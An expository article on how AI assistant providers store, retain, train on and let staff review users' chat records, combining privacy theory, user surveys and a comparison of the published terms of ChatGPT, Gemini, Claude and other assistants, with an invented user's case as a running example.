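# Secondary use of what users tell AI assistants in confidence

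## Chat records and secondary use

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about their illnesses, debts, marriages and lawsuits. The company that runs an assistant, its provider, stores these conversations. A chat record consists of the stored prompts, answers and uploaded files, together with the related account and device data. Secondary use of a chat record is any use of it, or of what it reveals, for a purpose other than the one the user disclosed it for. For example, if someone mentions an illness to get a meal plan, that fact might reach an insurer, a fraudster looking for victims or a company that compiles profiles of people.

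### What an assistant stores

Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, a column for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, calls the language models behind AI assistants "stateless" because they keep no record of an exchange after answering. Instead, the app around the model saves prompts and answers. It may also convert them into vector embeddings, lists of numbers that let the software search past remarks for anything relevant to a new question. Some systems also log the hidden steps in which the software looks up stored facts and adds them to the user's prompt. One remark can therefore be stored in several places, which makes it harder to delete.

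AI companies collect more than the text of conversations. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, lists in its *US privacy policy* (2026) the user's name, contact details, date of birth and payment information, prompts and any uploaded files, images or audio, and the IP address, device identifiers, general location and time of each request. For people on its Free and Go plans, it also records which ads they view, and advertisers may tell it what those people bought. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, which covers Claude, similarly lists name, email address, phone number, payment information, inputs and outputs.

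Joan, an invented user, tells an assistant that she has diabetes and has missed two mortgage payments. She wants a cheap meal plan and a letter asking her lender for more time. Her chat record now holds a diagnosis and a sign of financial distress, next to her email address and her phone's identifier.

### Primary and secondary use

The primary use of a chat record is to answer the user in the conversation that produced it. For Joan, that means the meal plan and the letter. The same record could be used for many other purposes.

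| Use | What it would mean for Joan | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | The assistant writes the meal plan and the letter | Primary |
| Remembering | A month later the assistant brings up her diabetes when she asks about restaurants | On the border |
| Safety review | A filter flags a despairing line and an employee reads the conversation | Secondary |
| Training | The provider adds her messages to the text from which its next model learns | Secondary |
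| Advertising | She sees ads for glucose monitors or debt consolidation | Secondary |
| Sale | A data broker, which trades in data about people who are not its customers, buys the record or a label drawn from it | Secondary |
| Pricing | An insurer quotes her a higher premium | Secondary |

Memory is a borderline case of secondary use because the assistant uses a fact outside the conversation where Joan disclosed it, sometimes for the purpose she had in mind and sometimes not. She may be glad of the restaurant advice but may not want the assistant to mention her arrears while her sister is looking at the screen.

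Secondary use is a neutral term because some secondary uses may benefit the user. For example, a safety reviewer who reads Joan's despairing line may help her. Providers differ in which secondary uses they adopt. OpenAI's stated purposes include training (unless the user opts out), ad personalisation on its Free and Go plans, and monitoring for fraud and misuse. Anthropic says that it does not sell user data, that Claude carries no ads, and that users control whether their conversations improve its models.

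Three secondary uses of confided facts deserve the most attention because they can deprive the user of money or opportunities. Underwriting is an insurer's or lender's decision whether to accept a person, and at what price. Fraud targeting means using information about people to choose whom to defraud and what story to tell them. Profiling means compiling one person's recorded or inferred traits into a profile and using it to treat that person differently. A profile can also aid the other two uses, since both an underwriter and a fraudster could use an entry such as "diabetic, behind on mortgage."

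### Five links between a confidence and a harm

A fact that Joan confides can harm her in one of these ways only if five things happen. The provider records it. The provider or someone else keeps it. It reaches someone new or is used for a new purpose, or someone infers it from other traces. Someone ties it to her name. And someone uses it in a decision about her.

Joan makes the record herself by typing, unless no provider receives her words, as when a person runs a model on her own computer. Whether the record is kept depends on the provider's rules and on what she does next. OpenAI keeps a conversation until the user deletes it, then removes it within 30 days. It makes exceptions for legal duties, security and fraud prevention, and for text it has already stripped of identifiers and used to improve its models. If Joan deletes the chat the next morning, she shortens her exposure but can't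 be certain she has ended it.

Providers can share user data in the ordinary course of business. OpenAI's policy allows disclosure to vendors, to government authorities, to the buyer of the business in a merger or bankruptcy and, in limited form, to marketing partners. Data can also be stolen or exposed by accident. Even if a record stays where it is, someone may infer a private fact from it. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, gives an example in Stanford's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations*. A user asks for low-sugar or heart-friendly recipes without mentioning an illness. The provider's software classifies her as having a health vulnerability, she starts seeing ads for medication, and the label could eventually reach an insurance company. King presents this as a realistic scenario rather than a documented case, and the claim about insurers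 most needs evidence.

Identifying Joan looks easy while the record is in her account. It becomes hard once a company de-identifies the record by removing names and account details. But deleting the account fields doesn't change the text of her letter to the lender, which contains her name, her address and probably her loan number. Some misuses also don't require a legal name, since a fraudster can use a phone number and an advertiser a device identifier.

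Then someone has to act on the information. A life insurer that learns of the diabetes might raise its quote. A fraudster who knows about the two missed payments could ring her, pose as the lender's hardship department and ask for a fee to stop the foreclosure. A loan company could put her on a list of people short of cash and offer her credit at a very high interest rate.

Because all five links must hold, the chance of harm by any one route is a product of conditional chances:

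P(harm) = P(recorded) × P(kept | recorded) × P(moved or inferred | kept) × P(named | moved or inferred) × P(used | named)

If, for illustration, the provider records and keeps everything and each of the other three terms is one in ten, Joan's risk is one in a thousand. That is small for her, but across 100 million users it comes to 100,000 people. The terms depend heavily on the route. A thief who takes over her account gets the text and her name in one step, so the naming term rises to about one and her risk by that route to one in a hundred. Her total risk is the sum of the risks from several routes.

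Each kind of evidence covers only some of these links. Surveys of what users disclose show what there is to record. Providers' terms help establish what is recorded and kept, while memory and advertising features are evidence of what is kept and how it moves inside a company. Measurements of trackers, the third-party code that reports a visitor's activity to other firms, provide evidence of movement and naming. Reported leaks and sales show movement, and the price of a stolen record suggests how it might be used. Insurers' practice and court records come closest to showing the decision itself. Experiments on models test whether a fact used in training can reach a stranger, and experiments on text test inference and naming. Laws and technical safeguards are relevant to the links they break.

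Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, sorted 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, and found that 92% dealt with models memorising their training data or with cryptographic protection against direct leaks of chats. Less than 8% dealt with inferring personal traits, leaks through AI agents or gathering scattered public facts about a person. The large literature on memorisation therefore provides little evidence about how likely Joan's whole chain is.

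A lack of complaints from victims is also weak evidence that no harm occurred. A person who pays a higher premium rarely learns which piece of information raised it. In 1973, US government advisers wrote that people may never discover that a computer record caused their trouble with an institution, and gave this as one reason so few lawsuits over record-keeping had reached the courts. The Electronic Privacy Information Center republishes their chapter as *Safeguards for Privacy*.

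### Why reuse can wrong someone

A user may be wronged even when some of the five links needed for harm are missing. If an employee of the provider reads Joan's message out of curiosity and does nothing with it, Joan loses no money, but most people would still say the employee wronged her. This is hard to explain if privacy is defined as secrecy, because she gave the text to the company herself.

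The legal scholar Daniel Solove avoids this difficulty by treating privacy as a family of related problems with no single essence. *Against Privacy Essentialism* (Solove, 2026) defends this view and warns that narrow definitions lead courts and compliance officers to overlook real harms. Secondary use is one of these problems. A Seton Hall Law summary of Solove's categories gives the example of US census data, which the government collected to apportion seats in Congress and then used to identify and intern people of Japanese descent during the Second World War. Solove's critics María Angel and Ryan Calo reply that an open-ended list gives no test for what belongs on it. The census example therefore shows that secondary use can be terrible, but doesn't explain what makes it wrong in general.

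*Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, the 1973 report of a committee that advised the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, proposed a code of fair information practice with five principles. One is that people must have a way to stop information they gave for one purpose from being used for another without their consent. The other four are that record systems should not be secret, that people should be able to see their records and how organisations use them, that people should be able to correct their records, and that organisations should keep data reliable and guard against misuse. The committee's members included Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who had written the early chatbot ELIZA.

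The committee turned this into a working rule. An organisation may use identifiable data only within "the stated purposes of the system as reasonably understood by the individual", unless that person gives explicit and informed consent. Stating a purpose in a privacy policy is therefore not enough if Joan could not reasonably have understood that her letter to the lender would also serve that purpose. The committee based the rule on what it called mutuality. Records usually serve both parties, so neither the person nor the organisation should decide alone what happens to them.

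Secondary use of chat records relies heavily on users' consent. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that the model of notice and consent falsely assumes people can grasp all the relevant facts when they agree. To meet that assumption, Joan would have to foresee what a future owner of the company might do with a remark about her blood sugar.

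Her alternative, which *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) first set out at length, is that information carries the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Whether a flow of information respects privacy depends on whether it fits those norms. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes each flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes, such as "in confidence" or "with a warrant"). Changing a single parameter can turn a proper flow into a breach. For example, a priest is an appropriate recipient of a confession, but a third party to whom he repeats it is not. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the subtler example of a doctor who may share a patient's symptoms with colleagues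 to help with a diagnosis, but not the patient's name.

Before judging a new practice that breaks an old norm, Nissenbaum asks whose interests it serves, how it affects values such as fairness and autonomy, and whether it advances the purposes of the setting. The last question matters in medicine, for example, because patients who fear that their details will be shared may lie to their doctors or stay away, which harms their own health and sometimes other people's. Similarly, if Joan expects an insurer to see her words, she will leave out the diabetes, and the meal plan will be worse.

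The theory is harder to apply to an assistant than to a priest, because nobody has settled which setting an assistant belongs to. Joan's message would fit a clinic, a debt adviser's office or a search engine. Doctors and banks owe their clients legal duties of confidence, but a company that runs a chatbot may owe her much less. Under the theory, a judge assessing a new technology should find a similar older setting, as scholars once compared search engines to public libraries, and then weigh any departure from its norms against the benefits. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis argues that leaving these choices open is risky, because well-funded companies would usually win court disputes over which comparison fits and which benefits count.

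Contextual integrity also has a gap on secondary use, because its five parameters describe information passing between parties. If Joan's provider keeps her record in-house and starts using it to choose ads, the sender, the recipient and the type of information can all stay the same. Nissenbaum reports that her collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add use as a parameter and that she is increasingly persuaded, partly because a company can obtain data by buying the firm that holds them. The 1973 principle covers in-house reuse directly, but contextual integrity better explains why a breach remains a breach after the user has clicked "agree".

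The main reply to both accounts is that some reuse benefits users and the public. Training on real conversations can make later answers better, and monitoring catches people who use an assistant to plan fraud. Records of many patients can reveal a contaminated restaurant or a toxic chemical, and Nissenbaum accepts that public health may sometimes override a patient's own preference. The 1973 HEW committee also allowed departures from its principles, but only if the law authorised them and they served a significant interest of the individual or "some paramount societal interest". It wrote separate rules for statistics and research. It wanted organisations to store research data apart from the data they used to judge individuals, and it wanted the law to protect records held only for research from subpoenas.

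That separation shows that the reply is persuasive for uses that lead to no decision about Joan, such as counting how many users report a drug's side effect, but much weaker for underwriting. An insurer could still argue that healthy customers pay when sick applicants conceal their illnesses, and that accurate prices are fairer to everyone else. But the insurer can ask Joan directly, on a form whose purpose she understands. If it takes the answers from her conversations instead, users will learn to withhold such information, and the records will become much less useful for research and training.

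## Surveys and interviews on what users disclose and expect

In mid-2024, about a third of UK adults used an AI assistant at least once a week, according to *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025). Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 people on Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. The sample closely matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. They then analysed answers from 906 of the weekly users about what they type into assistants and what they think happens to it.

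More than 92% of those who used an assistant at work said they never entered bank details, passwords or passport numbers. Grosse and Ebert also asked how often people edit sensitive information out of a prompt, for example by changing a name.

| Answer | At work (601 users) | In leisure time (763 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Never enter sensitive information | 28.8% | 36.7% |
| Always edit it | 22.3% | 13.0% |
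| Sometimes edit it | 20.0% | 12.8% |
| Rarely edit it | 10.2% | 11.7% |
| Never edit it | 18.8% | 25.8% |

People were more careful with information at work, where it may belong to a client or an employer, than with their own affairs. In their leisure time, half of users shared at least some sensitive information without editing it.

Of surveyed users, 36% knew that providers might use their conversations to train models, 54% did not know, and 10% believed that this did not happen. 14% knew that they could opt out.

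Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues also used Prolific for *Hoovered up as a data point* (2025), surveying 211 UK residents who used an assistant at least monthly. Of these, 76% had already heard that providers train models on chats, about twice the share Grosse and Ebert found. The wording may explain the difference, since Grosse and Ebert asked about respondents' own data, whereas Malki and colleagues described a scenario about "a user". Someone can know that companies train on chats without realizing that this could include their own.

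Of the 211 respondents, 61 knew that the opt-out existed, but only 15 had used it. After seeing a mock settings page, 36% thought that opting out would remove whatever the model had already learned from them, and 43% thought that deleting their chats would make the model lose those patterns within days. But traces can stay in a model until its developer retrains it from scratch, which costs too much to do for each request. Most respondents (76%) also expected deletion to erase the chats themselves immediately, although OpenAI's limit is 30 days.

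### What conversation logs contain

Self-reports miss disclosures that people don't recognise as disclosures. Grosse and Ebert point out that someone who asks an assistant for help with depression may not think of this as sharing sensitive information. Chat logs avoid this problem because they contain what people typed. *Trust No Bot*, the best-known early log study, was published by Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues in 2024. It found widespread disclosure in real ChatGPT conversations and showed that software designed to spot names and other identifiers misses much of it.

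In February 2026, Zaman and Garimella collected complete ChatGPT histories from paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan for *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026). They used a language model to check 1,242,109 user messages for 20 categories of personal information, and found at least one in 34.5% of the messages. The median user first disclosed something personal within the first 14% of their history.

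Most of this information was about everyday life. Among the messages with personal content, 25% concerned work or education, 19% lifestyle and habits, 12% mood or personality, and 11% location. Wealth or salary made up 6% and physical health 4%, or about 20 and 13 of every thousand messages overall. Personal identifiers and account credentials made up only about 2% each.

These numbers are compatible with the surveys because people seem to withhold their passport numbers and passwords while describing their circumstances freely. Joan could truthfully tell a surveyor that she never shares her bank details, even though her message contains her diagnosis and her arrears.

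The 34.5% figure is only a rough guide to users in general. It depends on the language model's labelling and counts harmless remarks about a course or a hobby alongside serious disclosures. People willing to give researchers their whole chat history may also have less to hide than people who refuse, in which case the true rate of sensitive disclosure is higher.

### Why people confide despite their doubts

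Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 US adults who used ChatGPT at least monthly. Of these, 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% their finances, 27% their mental health and 13% legal matters. Since 82% and 47% add up to 129%, at least 29% of the sample both regarded chats as sensitive and had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT. The survey recorded topics rather than messages, so a question about stretching counts the same as one about a cancer diagnosis.

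Researchers call this gap between stated concern and behaviour the privacy paradox. One explanation is that people need to disclose things to get a useful answer. Some of Malki and colleagues' respondents complained that the assistant gave generic replies when they kept their prompts vague. Others had given up on privacy, and one wrote that "not using the app doesn't even protect you".

The assistant's manner can also affect how much users disclose. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 US users who had found a chatbot empathic. Almost all said they shared more when it seemed to understand them, and most took no steps to protect themselves, even though almost all regarded the empathy as a simulation. One participant felt less embarrassed because the listener was a computer program. Because Cao and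 colleagues recruited only people who had experienced this empathy, and all 21 had used chatbots for therapy or companionship, their results offer little evidence about people who mainly use assistants to write code.

People also differ in who they think they are talking to. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, interviewed 12 disabled US adults about what they tell assistants. Six found it easier to disclose a disability to an assistant than to a person, because they thought of the assistant as a helper that would not judge them. One of them was more willing to tell an assistant than a rideshare driver that they were blind, since drivers had cancelled after hearing it. Three others thought of the company that stores the data and disclosed less than they would to someone they trusted. The same person can think of an assistant in both ways. One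 participant had written their disability into an assistant's instructions and later received a quick rejection for an internship at the company that made it. Nothing in the interview shows that the company checked, but the participant said, "I do wonder if they looked at my history."

If people disclosed only because they didn't know the risks, telling them should change their behaviour. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) tested part of this with ten computer science students at a US university. The students completed tasks on a copy of ChatGPT's interface, first without and then with a panel that appeared when a message contained names, addresses or similar details. The panel offered to mask the details and linked to the memory and training settings.

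Seven of the ten students had already worried about where their data goes before the tasks. At least a week afterwards, all ten could describe ways of masking details, which the panel had made them practise, up from three before. Only one named the training opt-out, down from two, even though the panel had a button for it. The researchers supplied the personal data in the tasks and tested what students could recall, so the study doesn't show whether the students later typed less about themselves.

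### Which secondary uses people accept

Malki and colleagues gave respondents short scenarios about what might happen to a user's chats, and asked whether they had heard of each one and how much it worried them on a five-point scale. The last column below combines the top two points of that scale.

| Scenario | Had heard of it | Highly concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The company trains its models on chats | 75.8% | 9.0% |
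| Company staff read chats | 39.8% | 25.2% |
| The authorities use chats as evidence | 46.4% | 29.4% |
| The company sells health insights to advertisers | 39.3% | 51.7% |
| The company sells financial predictions to credit agencies, affecting the user's credit score | 19.9% | 59.2% |
| A cyberattack leaks chats with names and email addresses | 51.7% | 63.0% |

Respondents objected most to commercial resale and theft, and least to training. They may be less concerned about training because they think of it as ordinary product improvement and don't realise that a model can memorise what it trains on.

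Tran and colleagues, by contrast, found that neither the recipient of people's ChatGPT conversations nor the purpose of the transfer had a detectable effect on how appropriate people found it. Each of their 300 participants rated 30 vignettes, short scenarios with randomly varied details. In each one, the participant's conversations went to a recipient, such as a hospital, a technology company or an insurance company, for a purpose such as research or personalised advertising.

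Only the safeguards affected the ratings. Collecting the data without telling people lowered the rating by about 4 points out of 100 compared with asking for consent beforehand. Leaving in identifying details lowered it by 2 points, and not anonymising the conversations lowered it by 1.4. These effects are small compared with the general disapproval. The average rating was 38, and the researchers' statistical model predicts a rating of only 41 even for a hospital that obtained consent, anonymised the chats and removed identifying details.

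The two results conflict less than they seem to. Malki and colleagues spelled out a consequence, such as a damaged credit score. Tran and colleagues combined recipients and purposes at random, so a participant might read about an insurance company that wanted the chats in order to fight terrorism. None of their purposes involved setting a price or refusing cover, so their finding doesn't show that people are indifferent to underwriting.

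Interviews better show the conditions under which people would agree to secondary use. Five of the 12 disabled participants accepted it more readily if the company could not link the data to them and the use served a collective purpose. One wanted the data used only for research, and another would share more to contribute to science. A third proposed that companies keep the data for no more than a year. A participant who worked in assistive technology saw a direct benefit, because conversations with disabled people might correct stereotypes in a model's training data.

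Taheri and colleagues also cite a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind that shows how much it can matter who receives the data. When a sensitive document needed reading, 60% of respondents would rather use an AI tool than ask a person, provided that the tool kept no copy of the images and passed none on. If a technology company would receive the images, only 17% of those with disabilities chose the tool.

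Participants had mixed views of memory features. Seven of the 12 welcomed not having to explain their disability again. But one participant had told an assistant that caregivers prepare their drinks, and the assistant now ended every reminder to drink water with advice to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap. Two participants said they judged such reuse by its relevance to the new question, and one of them also wanted the assistant to say where the fact had come from.

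People who use assistants as romantic companions can be much less tolerant. *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (Azam, Karim and Das, 2026) analysed 2,909 posts from 79 Reddit communities, written between November 2024 and November 2025. Posters treated their chats like diaries. One deleted their account because the company planned to train on roleplay that the user regarded as their own story, and another compared stored memories to surveillance at home. Others complained that they could not fully delete a conversation.

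This evidence shows what objections people have but not how common they are. Azam and colleagues found the posts by searching for words such as "privacy" and "delete data", which favours people with complaints. Users who are content with their companion app have little reason to write such a post.

### Whether users speak "in confidence"

Most users do not talk to AI assistants in confidence, if that means expecting their words to stay private. Tran and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement that their chats would stay private, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), and the average was 40. Answers varied widely, and some users do expect protection. A few of Cao and colleagues' participants assumed that the makers of an empathic chatbot would take particular care of their data.

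The phrase better describes how people think others should treat what they say. Someone who tells a secret to a friend who gossips may half expect it to get out, and can still be wronged when it does. One of Cao and colleagues' participants contrasted chatbots with healthcare professionals, who are "bound by medical laws". He knew the assistant was under no such duty, and this was his biggest concern about using it.

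A provider could argue that people who suspect reuse and keep typing have accepted it, but this argument is strongest for training and weak for uses that could cost people money. Three quarters of Malki and colleagues' respondents had heard of training, and few strongly minded it. Only a fifth of them had heard of a company selling financial predictions from chats to credit agencies, and people can't accept a use that has never occurred to them. The 1973 HEW committee's rule limits reuse to purposes that the person reasonably understands, so it would exclude such sales unless the user explicitly agreed to them.

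## What providers' terms say about retention, training and human review

Many users suspect that companies reuse their chats, but few know the rules. Providers state in their privacy policies, help pages and settings screens whether they train models on chats, how long they store the chats and who may read them, though finding this information takes patience.

### What the documents can and cannot show

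A published policy has some legal force. In the United States, for example, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that doesn't follow its own policy. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) sets automatic deletion after 18 months as the default, which is good evidence that Google has built a system to delete chats on that schedule.

A policy usually sets the limit of what a company allows itself to do, and the company may do far less. A provider that says it "may" use chats for training might use all of them or one in a thousand. Outsiders can't inspect the servers, so they can't confirm that a deleted chat is gone after 30 days or count how many chats employees read.

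Terms also change quickly. Google's May 2026 notice gave the same storage periods as the October one, but did not yet list the model's "thinking steps" among the data Google collects. In late August 2026, OpenAI added a menu that lets users choose whether a temporary chat can draw on stored memories, according to the technology site Notebookcheck.

### Two comparative studies

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, studied the consumer chatbots of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates hold nearly 90% of the US market. They collected 28 documents across the six companies, made up of each company's main privacy policy as it stood in May 2025, the documents it linked to, and those linked from the sign-up and settings screens of a new account. They labelled the contents by hand, using categories taken mainly from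 California's consumer privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's work.

The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumer chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose privacy policies don't mention the subject, so the researchers relied on a notice in the chat window of its assistant, Nova. Anthropic began training by default only in September 2025, when it switched from opt-in to opt-out. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI set no limit on how long they keep ordinary chats, and all six appear to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. Four of the six appear to train on the chats of users under 18, though Google does so only if the teenager opts in.

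King and colleagues also found that the main privacy policy rarely covered everything. For OpenAI, they had to read six documents, including four FAQ pages.

Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with two assistants that King and colleagues had left out, Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, collected policies, help pages and screenshots between 1 and 23 February 2026. The study omits Copilot and Meta AI because their makers build them into larger products that have their own data flows.

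Training was on by default in four of the five services. DeepSeek's policy permitted training and mentioned a right to opt out, but Christakis could not find a clear description of the setting. All five companies reserved the right to let people read chats.

Christakis also asked each assistant how likely it was that unpublished academic ideas typed into a chat would reach other users. Every answer began by calling the risk very low or negligible, then recommended precautions such as opting out of training or replacing real details with placeholders. Since models often make things up, including about themselves, Christakis treats these answers as evidence of what users are told, not of what the companies do.

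### Training defaults and opt-outs

Defaults matter because few people change them, as Malki and colleagues' survey showed. In ChatGPT, the opt-out is a switch labelled "Improve the model for everyone". Christakis cites an objection by King's team that this wording makes people feel guilty for refusing. Users lose nothing else by switching it off, since old chats stay visible. In Gemini, a single setting, "Keep activity", controls both chat history and training. A user who wants to reread last month's conversation about a diagnosis must therefore let Google train on it, unless they copy the text elsewhere. Turning the setting off also stops some connected apps from working.

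According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may keep de-identified copies of a Claude user's new or resumed chats for up to five years if the user allows training. Someone who resumes an old conversation with that setting on makes it available for training too.

Opting out of training doesn't stop every secondary use of a user's chats. Christakis found that at OpenAI and xAI, a user who has opted out but clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer allows the company to train on the whole conversation. When a user sends feedback to Google, it also collects up to the last 24 hours of their chats and keeps them for up to three years. Google states that users' settings don't control its use of chats to create anonymised data. Anthropic may use conversations flagged by its safety filters to improve those filters, whatever the user's training setting.

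Since January 2026, the terms of X, the social network through which many people use Grok, have given X a licence to use prompts and answers "for any purpose". X still offers a setting to opt out of training, but Christakis thinks the licence undercuts the opt-out.

Meta gives users the least choice about training. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that only users in Brazil and Europe could opt out, although Meta said it would not train in future on chats users had deleted. King and colleagues found no clear opt-out in Meta's documents in 2025, and Meta still tells users it uses their interactions to improve its AI.

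Europeans have more control because of the legal ground companies use for training. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) cites "legitimate interests", a ground in European data protection law that lets a company process personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the person's interests. Google relies on the same ground. This means neither company has to ask first, but users have a right to object.

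### How long providers keep chats

The table below lists the main terms. The entries for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude come largely from the companies' own current pages. Those for Copilot date from May 2025, and those for Grok and DeepSeek from February 2026. A dash marks a point that neither study establishes.

| Assistant | Training by default | Storage if the user does nothing | After deletion | Reviewed or flagged chats | Temporary chats | Business accounts |
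|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, with an opt-out | No time limit | Up to 30 days | No fixed limit where security or law requires storage | Up to 30 days; no training | No training by default; workspace can set storage period |
| Gemini | Yes, unless "Keep activity" is off | 18 months; user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | No figure in the notice | Up to 3 years, even after deletion | 72 hours; no training | Different terms may apply |
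| Claude | Yes, with an opt-out | No time limit; training copies up to 5 years | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years; safety scores up to 7 | No training | Separate commercial terms |
| Meta AI | Yes, no clear opt-out (2025) | No time limit (2025) | – | – | No storage in Incognito Chat, according to Meta | Meta may use chats with businesses to improve its AI |
| Copilot | Yes, with an opt-out | Limited period | – | – | – | Usually no training |
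| Grok | Yes, with an opt-out | – | About 30 days | No separate limit | About 30 days; no training | – |
| DeepSeek | Permitted; default unclear | – | – | No separate limit | – | – |

Both studies give 30 days as the storage period for Claude users who refuse training. On Anthropic's own page, the 30 days start when the user deletes a chat. The page gives no end date for chats left in the user's history.

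Deleting a conversation may also leave its attachments in the user's account. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* explains that uploaded files can be saved in a separate library, where they stay until the user deletes them there. If Joan uploads her mortgage statement and later deletes the chat, the statement could still be in her library.

OpenAI keeps a copy of each temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, a temporary chat can use memories from earlier conversations unless the user chooses otherwise before starting, and saving it turns it into an ordinary chat that OpenAI may train on. If a custom version of ChatGPT sends data to another company during a temporary chat, that company can keep it longer under its own policy.

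Google stores temporary chats with the user's account for 72 hours. Reviewers may read them to protect users and the public, and Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years. Google's notice doesn't explain which period applies to a temporary chat that a reviewer has read.

Meta makes the strongest written privacy promise, for Incognito Chat, which it launched in May 2026 and which processes messages in a secure environment on its servers. In *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*, Meta promises that nobody, including Meta, can read these conversations and that it doesn't save them. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) judged the feature a better fit for sensitive questions than a normal chat, but noted that questions remained about verifying the promise. Incognito Chat doesn't change the terms for ordinary Meta AI chats.

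Business accounts give users more protection from the provider but less from their employer. By default, OpenAI does not train on chats from its business, education and healthcare plans. But administrators of a business account may be able to read employees' chats, and on eligible Enterprise plans even temporary chats remain available to the employer's compliance tools for 30 days. When a shop uses Meta's AI to answer customers, both the shop and Meta can see the conversation (Meta, 2025).

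### Who reads the chats

OpenAI lets authorised staff and contractors read chats for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user who asks for support, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models unless the user has opted out. It says it logs every access. Google's reviewers judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and write better ones for its models to learn from. Turning off "Keep activity" stops this kind of review for future chats, but reviewers may still read them for safety reasons.

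Google and Anthropic separate chats from the user's account before reviewers see them, though the text may still name the writer. King and colleagues describe press interviews in which contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta said they routinely saw identifying details. The reporters could identify at least one person from chats the workers shared. This is some of the only evidence here of what providers do rather than what they promise, and it covers only Meta.

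In its Gemini notice, Google tells people not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, and OpenAI gives similar advice on a help page. Christakis praises the candour of Google's warning but argues that it can't relieve the company of its duty to protect what people type anyway. Users usually can't find out whether anyone has read a particular conversation. For the most sensitive topics, Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" that would keep human access to a minimum.

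### One chat over time

Suppose Joan types her message about her diabetes and her missed mortgage payments on 4 January 2027, with training switched on. The same day, a safety filter wrongly flags a despairing line as a breach of the provider's rules, and a reviewer reads the conversation. Joan deletes the conversation on 11 January. The table shows how long each copy could last, assuming the longer periods run from the day of the flag or review.

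| Copy | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Joan's account | Gone on 11 January | Gone on 11 January | Gone on 11 January |
| On the provider's ordinary servers | Gone by 10 February 2027 | No date in the notice | Gone by 10 February 2027 |
| Flagged or reviewed | As long as security or legal reasons require | Until January 2030 | Until January 2029; safety score until January 2034 |
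| De-identified or anonymised | No end date, if OpenAI made it before 11 January | No end date in the notice | No use in later training |
| Traces in a model already trained | As long as the model exists | As long as the model exists | As long as the model exists |

Without the flag or the review, most of the record would disappear within about five weeks. Once a reviewer has read Joan's chat, Google keeps a copy that she can't delete because it is no longer linked to her account. Anthropic keeps the safety score for seven years, but the score shows only that her chat triggered a filter and doesn't include her words.

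Whether deleting a chat keeps it out of training depends mostly on timing. Anthropic promises not to use deleted chats to train future models, and Christakis reads its terms as meaning that deletion also overrides the five-year storage period. But if a training run that includes Joan's message is already under way on 11 January, Anthropic doesn't remove the message. OpenAI keeps any copy it had already separated from her account before she deleted the chat, and the letter in that copy may still contain her name and address. Of the six companies King studied, only Microsoft described removing names, addresses and sensitive data from chats before training.

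If Joan had used a temporary chat instead, OpenAI would normally delete its copy by 3 February. Google would delete its copy by 7 January, though a reviewer's copy could last longer.

### Why retention matters, and why providers keep chats

A thief, a court or a company that buys the provider can only obtain a chat that still exists. The longer a provider keeps it, the more chances each of them has. If the provider has a constant chance p of a serious leak each year, the chance that a copy is exposed at least once in T years is:

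P(exposed) = 1 − (1 − p)^T

For illustration, let p be 1%. Joan's ordinary copy exists for 37 days, about a tenth of a year, so its chance of exposure is about 0.1%. A copy that lasts three years has a chance of about 3%, roughly 30 times as high. Removing her account details makes the longer-lived copy less dangerous, since a thief would have to recognise her from the text. The formula leaves out other risks that grow with time. The provider may change its terms while it still holds the chat, and better software may infer things from the text that nobody could infer when she wrote it.

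One of the three main reasons providers give for keeping chats is to detect abuse. If deletion removed everything immediately, someone who had used an assistant to plan a fraud could erase the evidence. OpenAI uses this reason to justify keeping content that breaks its rules. It is a good reason to keep flagged chats for a while, but a weaker one for keeping everyone's ordinary chats for years.

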